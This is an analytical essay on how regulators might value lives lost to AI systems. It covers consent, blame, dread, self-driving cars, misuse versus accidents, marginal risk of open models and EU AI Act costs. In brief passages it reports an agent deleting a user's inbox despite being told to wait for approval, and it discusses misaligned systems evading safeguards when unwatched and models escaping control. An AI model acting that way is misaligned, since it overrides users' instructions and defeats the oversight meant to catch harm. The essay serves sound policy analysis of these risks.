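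In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much difference consent makes to the risks people accept. He assumed that society finds acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, so accident records reveal what the public will accept. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefits, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

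Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got quite different results. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had not given it a benefit value. Without that point, acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8 power for voluntary ones, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 64 and 3.5 respectively. The new curves cross, so the data don't support any fixed ratio between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks. The data points were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method.

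Starr counted commercial flights as an involuntary risk, although most passengers choose to take them. Accident records also can't show whether people knew how much danger they were in. Starr himself attached caveats to his results, and the factor of 1,000 is not a sound basis for a rule.

The argument for respecting consent doesn't depend on Starr's number. It is an argument about freedom, so it supports letting informed adults take risks. It is harder to see why it would justify treating their deaths as smaller losses when a government is choosing which of two safety measures to fund. Consent also requires information. By choosing to use a chatbot, people can hardly have agreed to a risk of death that its developer hasn't measured or disclosed.

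### Blame, age and vulnerability

Many people do think that a victim's own conduct should affect how much others spend on safety. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe two surveys from 2006 for Britain's rail industry, one with 1,033 people in their homes and one with 1,957 people online. Interviewers offered a choice between two programmes that cost the same and would each prevent ten deaths over ten years, but from different causes. If a participant preferred one programme, they reduced the number of deaths it would prevent until the two seemed equally good. Someone who thought that saving four passengers was as good as saving ten trespassers therefore valued a trespasser at 0.4 of a passenger. These are some of the average results:

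| Person killed on the railway | Value relative to an adult passenger behaving responsibly |
|---|---|
| Child trespasser taking a short cut | 0.70 |
| Child trespasser committing vandalism | 0.51 |
| Adult trespasser taking a short cut | 0.41 |
| Adult who dies by suicide | 0.34 |
| Drunk adult who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

The researchers recommended using about 40% of the normal value for adults who behaved irresponsibly or illegally. The rail industry kept a single value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend the discount legally.

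A child who took a short cut counted for 1.7 times as much as an adult who did the same. Participants may have valued children's lives more, but they may also have blamed children less. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), written for HSE, included a study that varied age and blame separately. Participants gave priority both to victims under 40 and to those who were not responsible for their own deaths.

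If a regulator built this preference into its figures by valuing children's lives more, it would face the problem raised by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that a person's value would drop on a birthday. But a regulator can give children more protection while valuing every life equally. Suppose a chatbot feature costs $2 million a year per million users, and prevents 0.5 deaths a year among a million teenagers but only 0.05 among a million adults. The cost per life saved is $4 million for teenagers and $40 million for adults. If the regulator values every life at $14 million, the feature is worth requiring for teenagers only.

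Children are less able to judge a risk or avoid it, which weakens any argument that they consented to it. But the same is true of adults in a mental health crisis, so age is a rough guide to vulnerability, and a rule that protected only people known to be minors would leave out suicidal adults.

### Dread

Some deaths frighten people more than others, and fear is unpleasant even for those who never come to harm. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), the best-known account of this pattern, identified two main dimensions in people's ratings of 81 hazards. The first was dread, which people feel about hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair. The second was how unknown a hazard seems, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government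 to regulate it, while experts' ratings of risk mostly followed expected deaths.

Survey participants can ask for strict regulation of everything they fear, because they don't have to give anything up in return. British researchers made the question harder by asking people to choose which deaths to prevent. At the time, transport officials assumed that fear should raise the value of preventing a death. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million in accidents where passengers had little control or many people were at risk, 2.8 times the figure for roads. The multiplier came from expert judgement.

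London Underground began its own research after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In 1994 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes held 30 focus groups with about 220 people who used both the Underground and cars. Their risk of dying on the Underground was too small to ask them sensibly how much they would pay to reduce it, so the researchers asked them to compare two safety schemes. Each would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years at the same cost, one in small Underground accidents and the other on the roads. Forty-one per cent preferred the Underground scheme, 15% preferred the road scheme and 44% thought them equally good.

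The size of the preference depended on how the researchers averaged the answers. Suppose one person values preventing an Underground death twice as much as preventing a road death, and another values it half as much. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which favours the Underground, but averaging the road-to-Underground ratios also gives 1.25, which favours roads. The simple average in the 1994 study was 1.51 in favour of the Underground. The researchers later gave each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction of 1, then divided the average score for the Underground by the average for roads. This method gives 1 for the two people in the example, and it reduced the study's ratio to 1.16. Jones-Lee and Spackman regard this as effectively equal to the roads figure.

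Later studies using the revised method found no large premium for rail either:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Value relative to a road death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About 220 | Underground | 1.16 |
| 1998 | 130 | Rail | 0.83 |
| 2000 | 150 | Rail | 1.00 |
| 2000, frequent rail travellers only | Part of the 150 | Rail | 1.16 |

Between the last two studies, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy news coverage. The crash may have raised the value people put on rail safety, although the 2000 study also included more regular rail users. Even then, the average value only rose to match the one for road safety. In 2003 the rail industry adopted the roads figure for all its decisions.

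Chilton and colleagues investigated why fear had so little effect. They asked 78 people which of two small increases in their own risk of death they would rather accept, then raised the chosen increase until they would switch. Someone who is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million risk of being murdered and an extra 30 in 50 million risk of dying as a pedestrian gives murder three times the weight of a pedestrian death. Participants answered first knowing only the existing level of each risk, then again after learning the causes of death. If someone's ratio rises from 1 to 3 when she learns that one of the risks is murder, the increase measures her dread of murder.

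Murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places clearly frightened people, while pedestrian accidents hardly did. But people also gave less weight to risks that were already very low, such as dying in a train accident. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the researchers recommended using the roads figure of £1.38 million for all the causes they studied.

That is good evidence against a general premium for dread, but weaker evidence for exact equality. A low existing risk is not obviously a reason to care less about preventing the next death. If dread and the discount for low risks are both mistakes, they may cancel out for British trains but not for AI systems, whose existing risk nobody knows well.

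Surveys of this kind also have serious weaknesses. In a 1982 study of road safety, more than a third of the participants who would pay anything offered the same amount for two different reductions in risk. In another study, people offered only about 20% more to avoid three times the risk of an injury. Asking people to choose directly between causes avoids some of these problems, but the precise ratios it produces still deserve little confidence.

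Some of what people call dread concerns the harm itself. HSE has favoured doubling the normal value for cancer, partly because people fear it, but cancer also often involves a long illness before death. Participants in the study of age and blame gave priority to preventing deaths that follow years of serious pain. A regulator can count that suffering as an additional harm without giving extra weight to fear. When people know little about a hazard, regulators have a reason to require testing, since the results may show that the hazard needs more regulation or less.

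### Control and fairness

Passengers can't inspect a railway's signals or take over from the driver. British Rail treated this lack of control as a reason to value their lives more, though the later surveys gave little support for doing so. Control is more useful for deciding who should act. If only the railway can prevent a collision, the law should put the duty on the railway, whatever value it uses for a life. If passengers can also avoid an accident, a warning may be enough, but only if they can realistically follow it. For example, if most of the people who fall from a platform are drunk, a warning is a poor substitute for a barrier.

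How a risk is shared can matter even if everyone's life has the same value. Van de Poel quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-sharing that benefits her. Traffic endangers a pedestrian, but it also brings her deliveries and, if she needs one, an ambulance. People who breathe a factory's fumes while all the profits go elsewhere have a stronger complaint.

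Economists could object that spending extra to protect people who don't share the benefits will save fewer lives in total. A government can often deal with the unfairness by making the company compensate them, without changing the safety standard. But no company can compensate someone who has died. Suppose a change to a car's design would save two passengers for every additional pedestrian it killed. The change would reduce total deaths, but unfairly, because pedestrians would die to make other people's cars safer. A rule against moving risks from users to bystanders would be reasonable here, even if more people died overall.

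### Does a machine have to be safer than a person?

Self-driving cars are the best test of whether a death should count for more because a machine caused it. People demand more of machines. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how much safer than an average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Of the 1,745 people in their first study, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of accidents. In the third study, 1,925 people wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

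Overconfidence explains part of this. The median participant in the first study thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. When Shariff and colleagues told people that most drivers overrate themselves, those people rated their own driving lower and became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars didn't change significantly. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) reports a separate survey in *Risk Analysis*, which found that self-driving cars would have to cut traffic deaths by at least 75% for the public to tolerate them.

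Both surveys are several years old and concerned cars that were mostly hypothetical. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study from 2025 that covered about 56 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with nobody at the wheel. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million such miles. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

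| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The first row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo produces the analysis itself, but crash reports to federal regulators are public, and outsiders can repeat most of the calculations. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, and it covers cities with little snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

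Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for the data to show how much they reduce deaths. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. But the reduction in serious crashes is large enough that the cars probably save lives where they operate.

Waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect before allowing them can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 report from the research organisation RAND, which estimated that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and companies would improve them faster by learning from how they perform on real roads.

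An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and half of all driving would switch to self-driving cars as soon as the law allowed. Cars that were 10% safer would save 2,000 people a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save 18,000. If the government waits for the 90% safer cars, they arrive in 15 years. If it allows the 10% safer cars now, companies learn enough to build the 90% safer cars in ten years. Early approval then saves 20,000 people in the first ten years and another 90,000 in the next five, or 110,000 in total. If companies learned nothing extra from early approval, it would save only 30,000.

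Shariff and colleagues warn that early approval could also backfire if early crashes turn people against the technology. In the example, a backlash that stopped everyone from using the better cars for a little over six years would wipe out the gain. Proving that a car is 10% safer could also take billions of miles of driving, more than any company can manage with test cars alone.

Those objections are much weaker against a car that already prevents most serious crashes. If the reduction in deaths matched Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, the same switch would save 16,400 people a year, while perfect cars would save 20,000. Each year of waiting for perfect cars would therefore mean 16,400 more deaths, and the perfect cars would later save 3,600 more people a year than today's cars would. Waymo's results might not carry over to rural roads or snow, but that is a reason to test the cars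 there rather than to keep them off the streets where they already do well.

A stricter standard for machines still makes sense in some ways. A fault in a software update can affect every car in a fleet at once, so regulators can reasonably ask for evidence they wouldn't ask of one new driver. When evidence is limited, they can also require a safety margin in case the estimated risk is wrong, and reduce it as the cars drive more miles. It also matters which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average for human drivers includes crashes by drunk drivers, but a robotaxi may replace a sober professional. Waymo notes that no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxi drivers.

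People's dislike of being harmed by a safety device is a worse reason for different rules. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Unless that harm was far worse than the disease, they chose the more dangerous vaccine. Anyone who feels this way about self-driving cars can decline to ride in one, but a regulator who bans the cars also exposes pedestrians to more dangerous human drivers.

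### A teenager and a passer-by

Suppose two people die in incidents involving AI, and nobody intended either death. A 15-year-old boy dies by suicide after a companion chatbot he has talked to every night for months encourages him to harm himself. An AI agent running a warehouse's ventilation mistakenly releases toxic vapour into the street, killing a woman walking past.

Neither victim consented in a way that should weaken their protection. The boy chose to use the chatbot, but he was too young to judge the danger and probably knew nothing about it. A well-informed adult's consent would be a good reason to allow more freedom, such as talking for hours without reminders to take a break, but it would not excuse a hidden defect.

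An AI regulator should not use the British survey to justify spending only a third as much to prevent a suicide as to prevent another death. Participants were judging an adult who jumped from a platform, where the railway had done nothing to encourage it, and even in that case the rail industry refused to use the lower figure. A person in a suicidal crisis has also not made the kind of free choice that the argument from consent assumes.

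The boy's vulnerability justifies special precautions, such as a protocol for suicidal users and extra limits for minors. The warehouse agent can't identify who is in the street, so comparable rules for it would have to protect everyone. Differences in control also support different duties. The chatbot's operator can monitor conversations for signs of a crisis. The woman could do nothing to protect herself, but the warehouse can install a cut-off the agent can't override, and the agent's developer can test how it handles faulty readings.

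She also got nothing from the agent in return for the risk, unlike the warehouse and its customers. That strengthens her family's case for compensation without proof that anyone was careless. California doesn't let companies defend themselves by blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

Dread adds little in either case, though the boy's months of distress are themselves a harm. A machine's involvement mainly affects what evidence a regulator should collect. The regulator could compare the warehouse agent's record with that of human managers. The alternative to the chatbot might have been a friend, a counsellor or nobody, and some users may be alive because they had it to talk to. A regulator would need to count those people as well as the deaths, but the annual reports that California will require from chatbot operators don't have to include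 either number.

These reasons support requiring different precautions for the two systems, but not requiring precautions for only one of them. California's AI laws require the chatbot's operator to have a suicide-prevention protocol before anyone comes to harm, but they don't require equivalent planning for the agent's mistake. Other safety laws may apply to the warehouse, but the woman has at least as strong a claim to protection from the agent as the boy has to protection from the chatbot.

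## Should misuse and accidents be weighed alike?

Nobody intended the deaths of the teenager or the woman outside the warehouse. Suppose instead that a former employee had used the ventilation agent to release the vapour as the woman walked past. She would have lost just as much, but the regulator would have a different problem, because someone who wants to kill will look for a way round any safeguard that stops him.

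### How an attacker changes the problem

Engineers can often measure how often accidents happen. If an AI system has handled 3 million requests without a fatal error, its true rate of fatal errors is probably below one in a million, because a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of handling 3 million requests without one. The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones. An update can break that assumption, but the regulator can ask for new tests after each update.

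An attacker can search for the rare request that gets past a safeguard. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies therefore have reason to watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts responsible, which would do little to prevent accidents. A record with no attacks is also weak evidence of safety, since it may only mean that nobody capable has tried.

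Attackers can also switch tools. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, cites tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models with downloadable weights far more easily than those of American models. Suppose one safeguard blocks misuse that would kill ten people, another blocks accidents that would kill ten, and each costs $20 million. If attackers would kill seven of the ten anyway with another tool, the misuse safeguard saves three lives at $6.7 million each, while the accident safeguard saves ten at $2 million each. An agency that values every life at $14 million should require both. If it could require only one, it should choose the accident safeguard, even though it values murder victims' lives equally.

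Responsibility is also divided differently. When an AI agent sets a hospital's drug pumps incorrectly, the nurse who switched it on has usually done nothing wrong. The developer may have tested it badly, or the hospital may have given it too much authority. In a case of misuse, the user is a criminal and deserves most of the blame, but he won't take precautions, so others have to, and they can fail. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack.

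### Harms that fit neither class

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, mentions a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent had begun deleting her inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Neither she nor the developer wanted that, so it was an accident in the broad sense. But it differs from an accident caused by a misread sensor, because the agent did something its user had ruled out.

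*Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AI safety, divides such harms into mistakes, where the AI causes harm without realizing it, and misalignment, where it takes actions it knows the developer didn't intend. The inbox case could belong to either group, since the agent may have lost track of the instruction. The difference matters to a regulator because a misaligned system might get around safeguards much as a criminal would. An accident rate measured while people were watching the system closely could then be far lower than the rate when they weren't.

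Some harms involve neither a criminal nor a malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, and call for attention to the structure of incentives around the technology. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is also hard to classify, because the user is the victim. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, but a rule designed for terrorists makes little sense for a boy in crisis.

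The word "accident" can also sound too innocent. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggested calling a catastrophe from misaligned AI "gross negligence" or "recklessness". An objector replied that researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the term didn't apply to them. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger proposed asking whether the people who turned the system on wanted the outcome. That question quickly separates misuse from accidents in most cases, but it doesn't settle how badly the developer behaved. A company that knowingly releases a dangerous system may deserve more blame for an accident than a careful company does for a murder committed with its model.

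### Is an intended death a greater loss?

The case for equal weight is that the victims lose the same thing. A person murdered at 30 loses as many years of life as one killed at 30 by a faulty sensor. If a regulator would pay $20 million to prevent the murder but only $10 million to prevent the accident, the accident victim's family could reasonably ask why.

Several arguments favour spending more to prevent deliberate harm than accidents. Murder is a moral wrong as well as a loss of life, and protecting people from one another is among the oldest duties of government. A successful attack may also inspire imitators, whereas an accident doesn't. People who fear another attack may stop flying or lose trust in the authorities, so the damage spreads well beyond the victims.

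The points about imitators and trust are good reasons to count more consequences. If preventing one attack is likely to prevent another, the regulator should include the deaths from the second attack in its estimate, and it can also include the monetary value of lost business. It should do the same for accidents, since a bad crash could turn people against self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The argument from wrongdoing is harder to turn into a number. It gives the state a strong reason to catch and punish the murderer, but spending more on a chatbot's safeguards doesn't punish anyone.

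People also seem to overestimate how much damage deliberate acts do. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment had reduced his employees' pay. Some read that he had done it on purpose, to make them work harder for future profits, and others that he had made a mistake. The loss was identical, but those who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

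That result may reflect sound judgment, because it may really be worse to have a boss who cheats you than one who is unlucky. A second experiment made this explanation less likely by asking for simple addition. Fifty-five people read about a water shortage, then saw the resulting losses in quick succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. The losses totaled $2,862. People who believed that a man had deliberately diverted a river estimated $5,120 on average, 79% too high, while the others estimated $2,753. The error persisted even when people had a financial incentive to be accurate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*.

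The two accounts differ on the comparison group. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion of the river, and the Association describes a drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared a crime with a natural event, so it is less relevant to AI accidents.

Legal experts also judge harm as more severe when it is deliberate. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020), Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues gave 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people stories in which someone caused equivalent harm either deliberately or by accident. All three groups rated the deliberate harm as more severe. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, because they rated accidental harm lower than the others did and deliberate harm about the same.

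*Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, a later paper by Ames and Fiske, warns that society may spend more on addressing intended harms than unintended ones that do greater damage. The participants in these experiments were not asked to set a safety budget, and the samples were small. But the results are a good reason to write down the expected deaths from each risk before deciding how terrible it is.

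### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Counterterrorism offers a worked example of spending against people who adapt. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors and put many more armed air marshals on flights. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated what each measure cost per life saved:

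cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (share of risk removed × deaths expected each year without the new measures)

To estimate expected deaths, they assumed that without new security, an attack on the scale of September 11 would happen every ten years, an average of about 300 deaths a year. They considered this cautious because hijackings had killed nobody within the United States in the years before 2001.

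They then assumed that the new measures together would stop every such attack. Checks and intelligence before boarding would remove half of the risk. Doors, marshals, and resistance from passengers and crew would each remove a third of the rest, or 16.67% of the total. But marshals were on at most about 10% of flights, so their share fell to 1.67%. On these assumptions, the doors saved 50 lives a year for $40 million, and the marshals saved five for $900 million.

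The shares are guesses, so Stewart and Mueller varied them:

| Assumption | Doors: cost per life saved | Marshals: cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Security before boarding removes 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |
| Security before boarding removes none | $400,000 | $90 million |
| Passengers and crew don't resist | $533,000 | $120 million |
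| Marshals stop every attack on the 10% of flights they board, and nothing else works | – | $30 million |

Stewart and Mueller treated $1 million to $10 million per life saved as the normal limit for regulation. With the best-estimate shares and a limit of $10 million, the doors would be worth their cost even if such an attack happened only once in 125 years, while the marshals would be worth theirs only if there were nearly two attacks a year. So the dispute over the exact shares matters much less than it might seem.

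A more serious objection is that security often works by deterring attackers, and nobody can count the attacks that never took place. Stewart and Mueller accept that a large deterrent effect could make the marshals worthwhile, but they doubt that marshals on so few flights could have one. Their formula allows for deterrence, because an abandoned plot is part of the risk removed. The marshals would have to remove 30% of the risk to cost $10 million per life saved. That might be possible even with marshals on only 10% of flights, since hijackers can't tell which flights those are and may not want a long-planned attack to depend on avoiding them. Still, nobody has shown such an effect, and none of the marshals' 59 arrests between 2001 and the time of the study concerned terrorism. A later book by the pair put the reduction in risk at only 0.2%, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University.

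Deterrence can also make a measure look better than it is. The commentator Amore, in *The One Security Improvement that has Best Prevented a 9/11 Copycat Attack*, credits the doors with forcing terrorists to try other methods. If those other attacks kill people, the doors save fewer lives than the formula gives, so a regulator who counts deterred attacks as a benefit has to subtract the displaced ones. For example, if attackers kill two people by other means for every five the doors save from hijackings, the doors save 30 lives a year instead of 50, at a cost of $1.3 million per life, which is still excellent value.

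The study left out economic damage. Stewart and Mueller cite a RAND report that valued such damage at about as much as the lives lost, but the same report estimated that public spending costs the economy at least twice its budget, so the two corrections roughly cancel. They also argue that smoke alarms would save far more people for the same money, at $200,000 per life. They misstate this figure, which they quote earlier as $200,000 per year of life. If each person saved from a fire lived another 40 years, the alarms would cost about $8 million per life saved, which is still much less than the marshals but ten times as much as the doors. Moving the money would have been possible, since $719 million of the marshals' cost came from the federal budget.

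### Marginal risk

To apply the same formula to AI misuse, a regulator needs to know an AI system's marginal risk, which is the number of deaths it would add to those that attackers could cause without it. If criminals would kill 40 people a year with existing tools and 42 with a new model, the model's marginal risk is two deaths a year.

The idea became prominent in a debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that people who disagreed about the danger were often considering different parts of the problem. They proposed a common procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, assesses existing defences, gives evidence of the marginal risk, asks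 how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. By this standard, Kapoor and his colleagues found existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

Regulators who consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, avoid imposing costly restrictions on one that only repeats what a library already offers. The added risk must be measured in absolute terms, however. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The paper recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system escaping control. It also warns that nobody had settled whether the baseline should include other companies' AI.

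Companies soon began to include it. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses heightened marginal risk to help decide which dangers belong in a company's safety framework. When OpenAI studied the risks of its open-weight model that August, it compared the model with several already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that this comparison mattered more than it had for earlier releases because a company can do little about an open model after releasing it.

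*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in them to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and that it would then press the US government to act. OpenAI allowed itself a similar change only if this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and promised to remain more protective than the rival. Williams and her colleagues remark that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

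For misuse, the companies' reasoning works only if attackers know about the less guarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, often without seeing them. Williams and colleagues think these conditions often don't hold.

Total risk can grow even when each new model is accurately compared with existing ones. Suppose each new model raises expected deaths from misuse by 5% over the models already on the market. After 20 releases, expected deaths are 2.65 times as high, although every release looked acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the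 concern and notes that developers still use different baselines.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A reader correctly objected to this arithmetic with the case of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two such developers make a disaster 96% likely and the third raises that to 99.2%, so the third can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. But the example also supports the post's main complaint, since all three companies could make the same claim while disaster was almost certain.

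The concept remains in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends lighter measures for open models well below the frontier. It adds that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm a model will do, because people can modify the model afterwards, and it proposes a new evaluation after certain changes. California's SB 53 already avoids part of the problem, because a developer can't claim its exception for information available elsewhere by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

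### Do accidents have the same baseline?

A competitor's model is a much worse baseline for accidents than for misuse, because the people at risk aren't looking for the most dangerous product. Suppose two chatbots have 50 million users each, and each causes 0.2 deaths per million users a year with safeguards and one without. If the first company drops its safeguards, total deaths rise from 20 to 60 a year. If the second then does the same, they rise to 100. The second company's decision adds 40 deaths a year whether or not its rival has dropped its safeguards. A terrorist, by contrast, might need only one unguarded model, so a second could add fewer deaths.

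Loss of control resembles accidents in that each additional model can add to the total risk. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Williams and her colleagues warn that escaped systems could make each other more dangerous. They also doubt that blaming a rival would always work as a legal defense. In some jurisdictions, a worker who breathed asbestos at several mines can hold each owner liable, even though no single owner's precautions would have prevented the illness.

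Existing rules for accidents mostly don't use this baseline. California requires companion chatbot operators to have a suicide-prevention protocol, whether or not their rivals have one. European transport regulators, however, apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The equivalent for an AI agent that sets drug pumps would be to compare its safety with that of the nurses it replaces.

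A regulator can use that comparison to decide whether to allow the agent, but not how safe to make it. Suppose nurses' errors would kill 30 patients a year and the agent's would kill 20. The agent's marginal risk is negative, so banning it would lead to 10 more deaths a year. If a $30 million safeguard would prevent 15 of the 20 deaths, it would cost $2 million per life saved, and a regulator should require it even though the agent is already safer than the nurses.

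## What does it cost to avert a harm through AI rules?

The figures for the drug-pump safeguard, $30 million and 15 deaths prevented, were invented, because nobody has real ones for a rule about AI. To put such a rule in a table like Morrall's, an economist would need to know its cost and how many deaths it prevents. Several people have estimated costs, though for one European law their estimates range from about €10,000 to €400,000 per product. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the deaths prevented.

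### How 17% became €31 billion

In late 2020 the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated for the European Commission what the planned AI Act would cost. Their best-known estimate was that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then calculated that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years.

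CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the same researchers as the study, argues that the Center probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. The Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total. That correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. The 17% is also the added cost for a company that would otherwise meet none of the Act's requirements. Most developers already check that their systems are accurate, for example, so the Act adds less to their costs.

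The Center also warned that a small business could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its own work) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center seems to have added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. A company that already has such a system avoids most of this cost, and a company that builds one can reuse it for later products. Despite the criticism, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both numbers as upper limits.

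The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €10,000 for a high-risk system whose provider follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The German AI Association, whose members would have to pay, puts the cost at €300,000 a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what companies already do. According to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed because most of the Act had not begun to apply.

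Costs look much smaller for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, even under the strictest draft of the rules. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and the Center wanted lighter ones, so each had a reason to favor its own result. But the results are compatible, because the same paperwork takes up a far smaller share of a frontier developer's budget than of a start-up's.

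### What Europe expected to save

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The changes to the AI Act would account for €297 million to €433 million a year:

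| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Simplify documents for medium-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
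| End registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |
| Supervise more systems centrally | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

Nearly all of the total comes from the first two rows, and both rest on thin evidence. The €1,000 is the Commission's guess at how much the training duty adds to what companies would spend on training anyway. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had promised to comply early. Without standards, 20% of respondents expected their costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Counting those companies as expecting no increase gives the 34% average. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the first saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The exact percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies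 answered the question.

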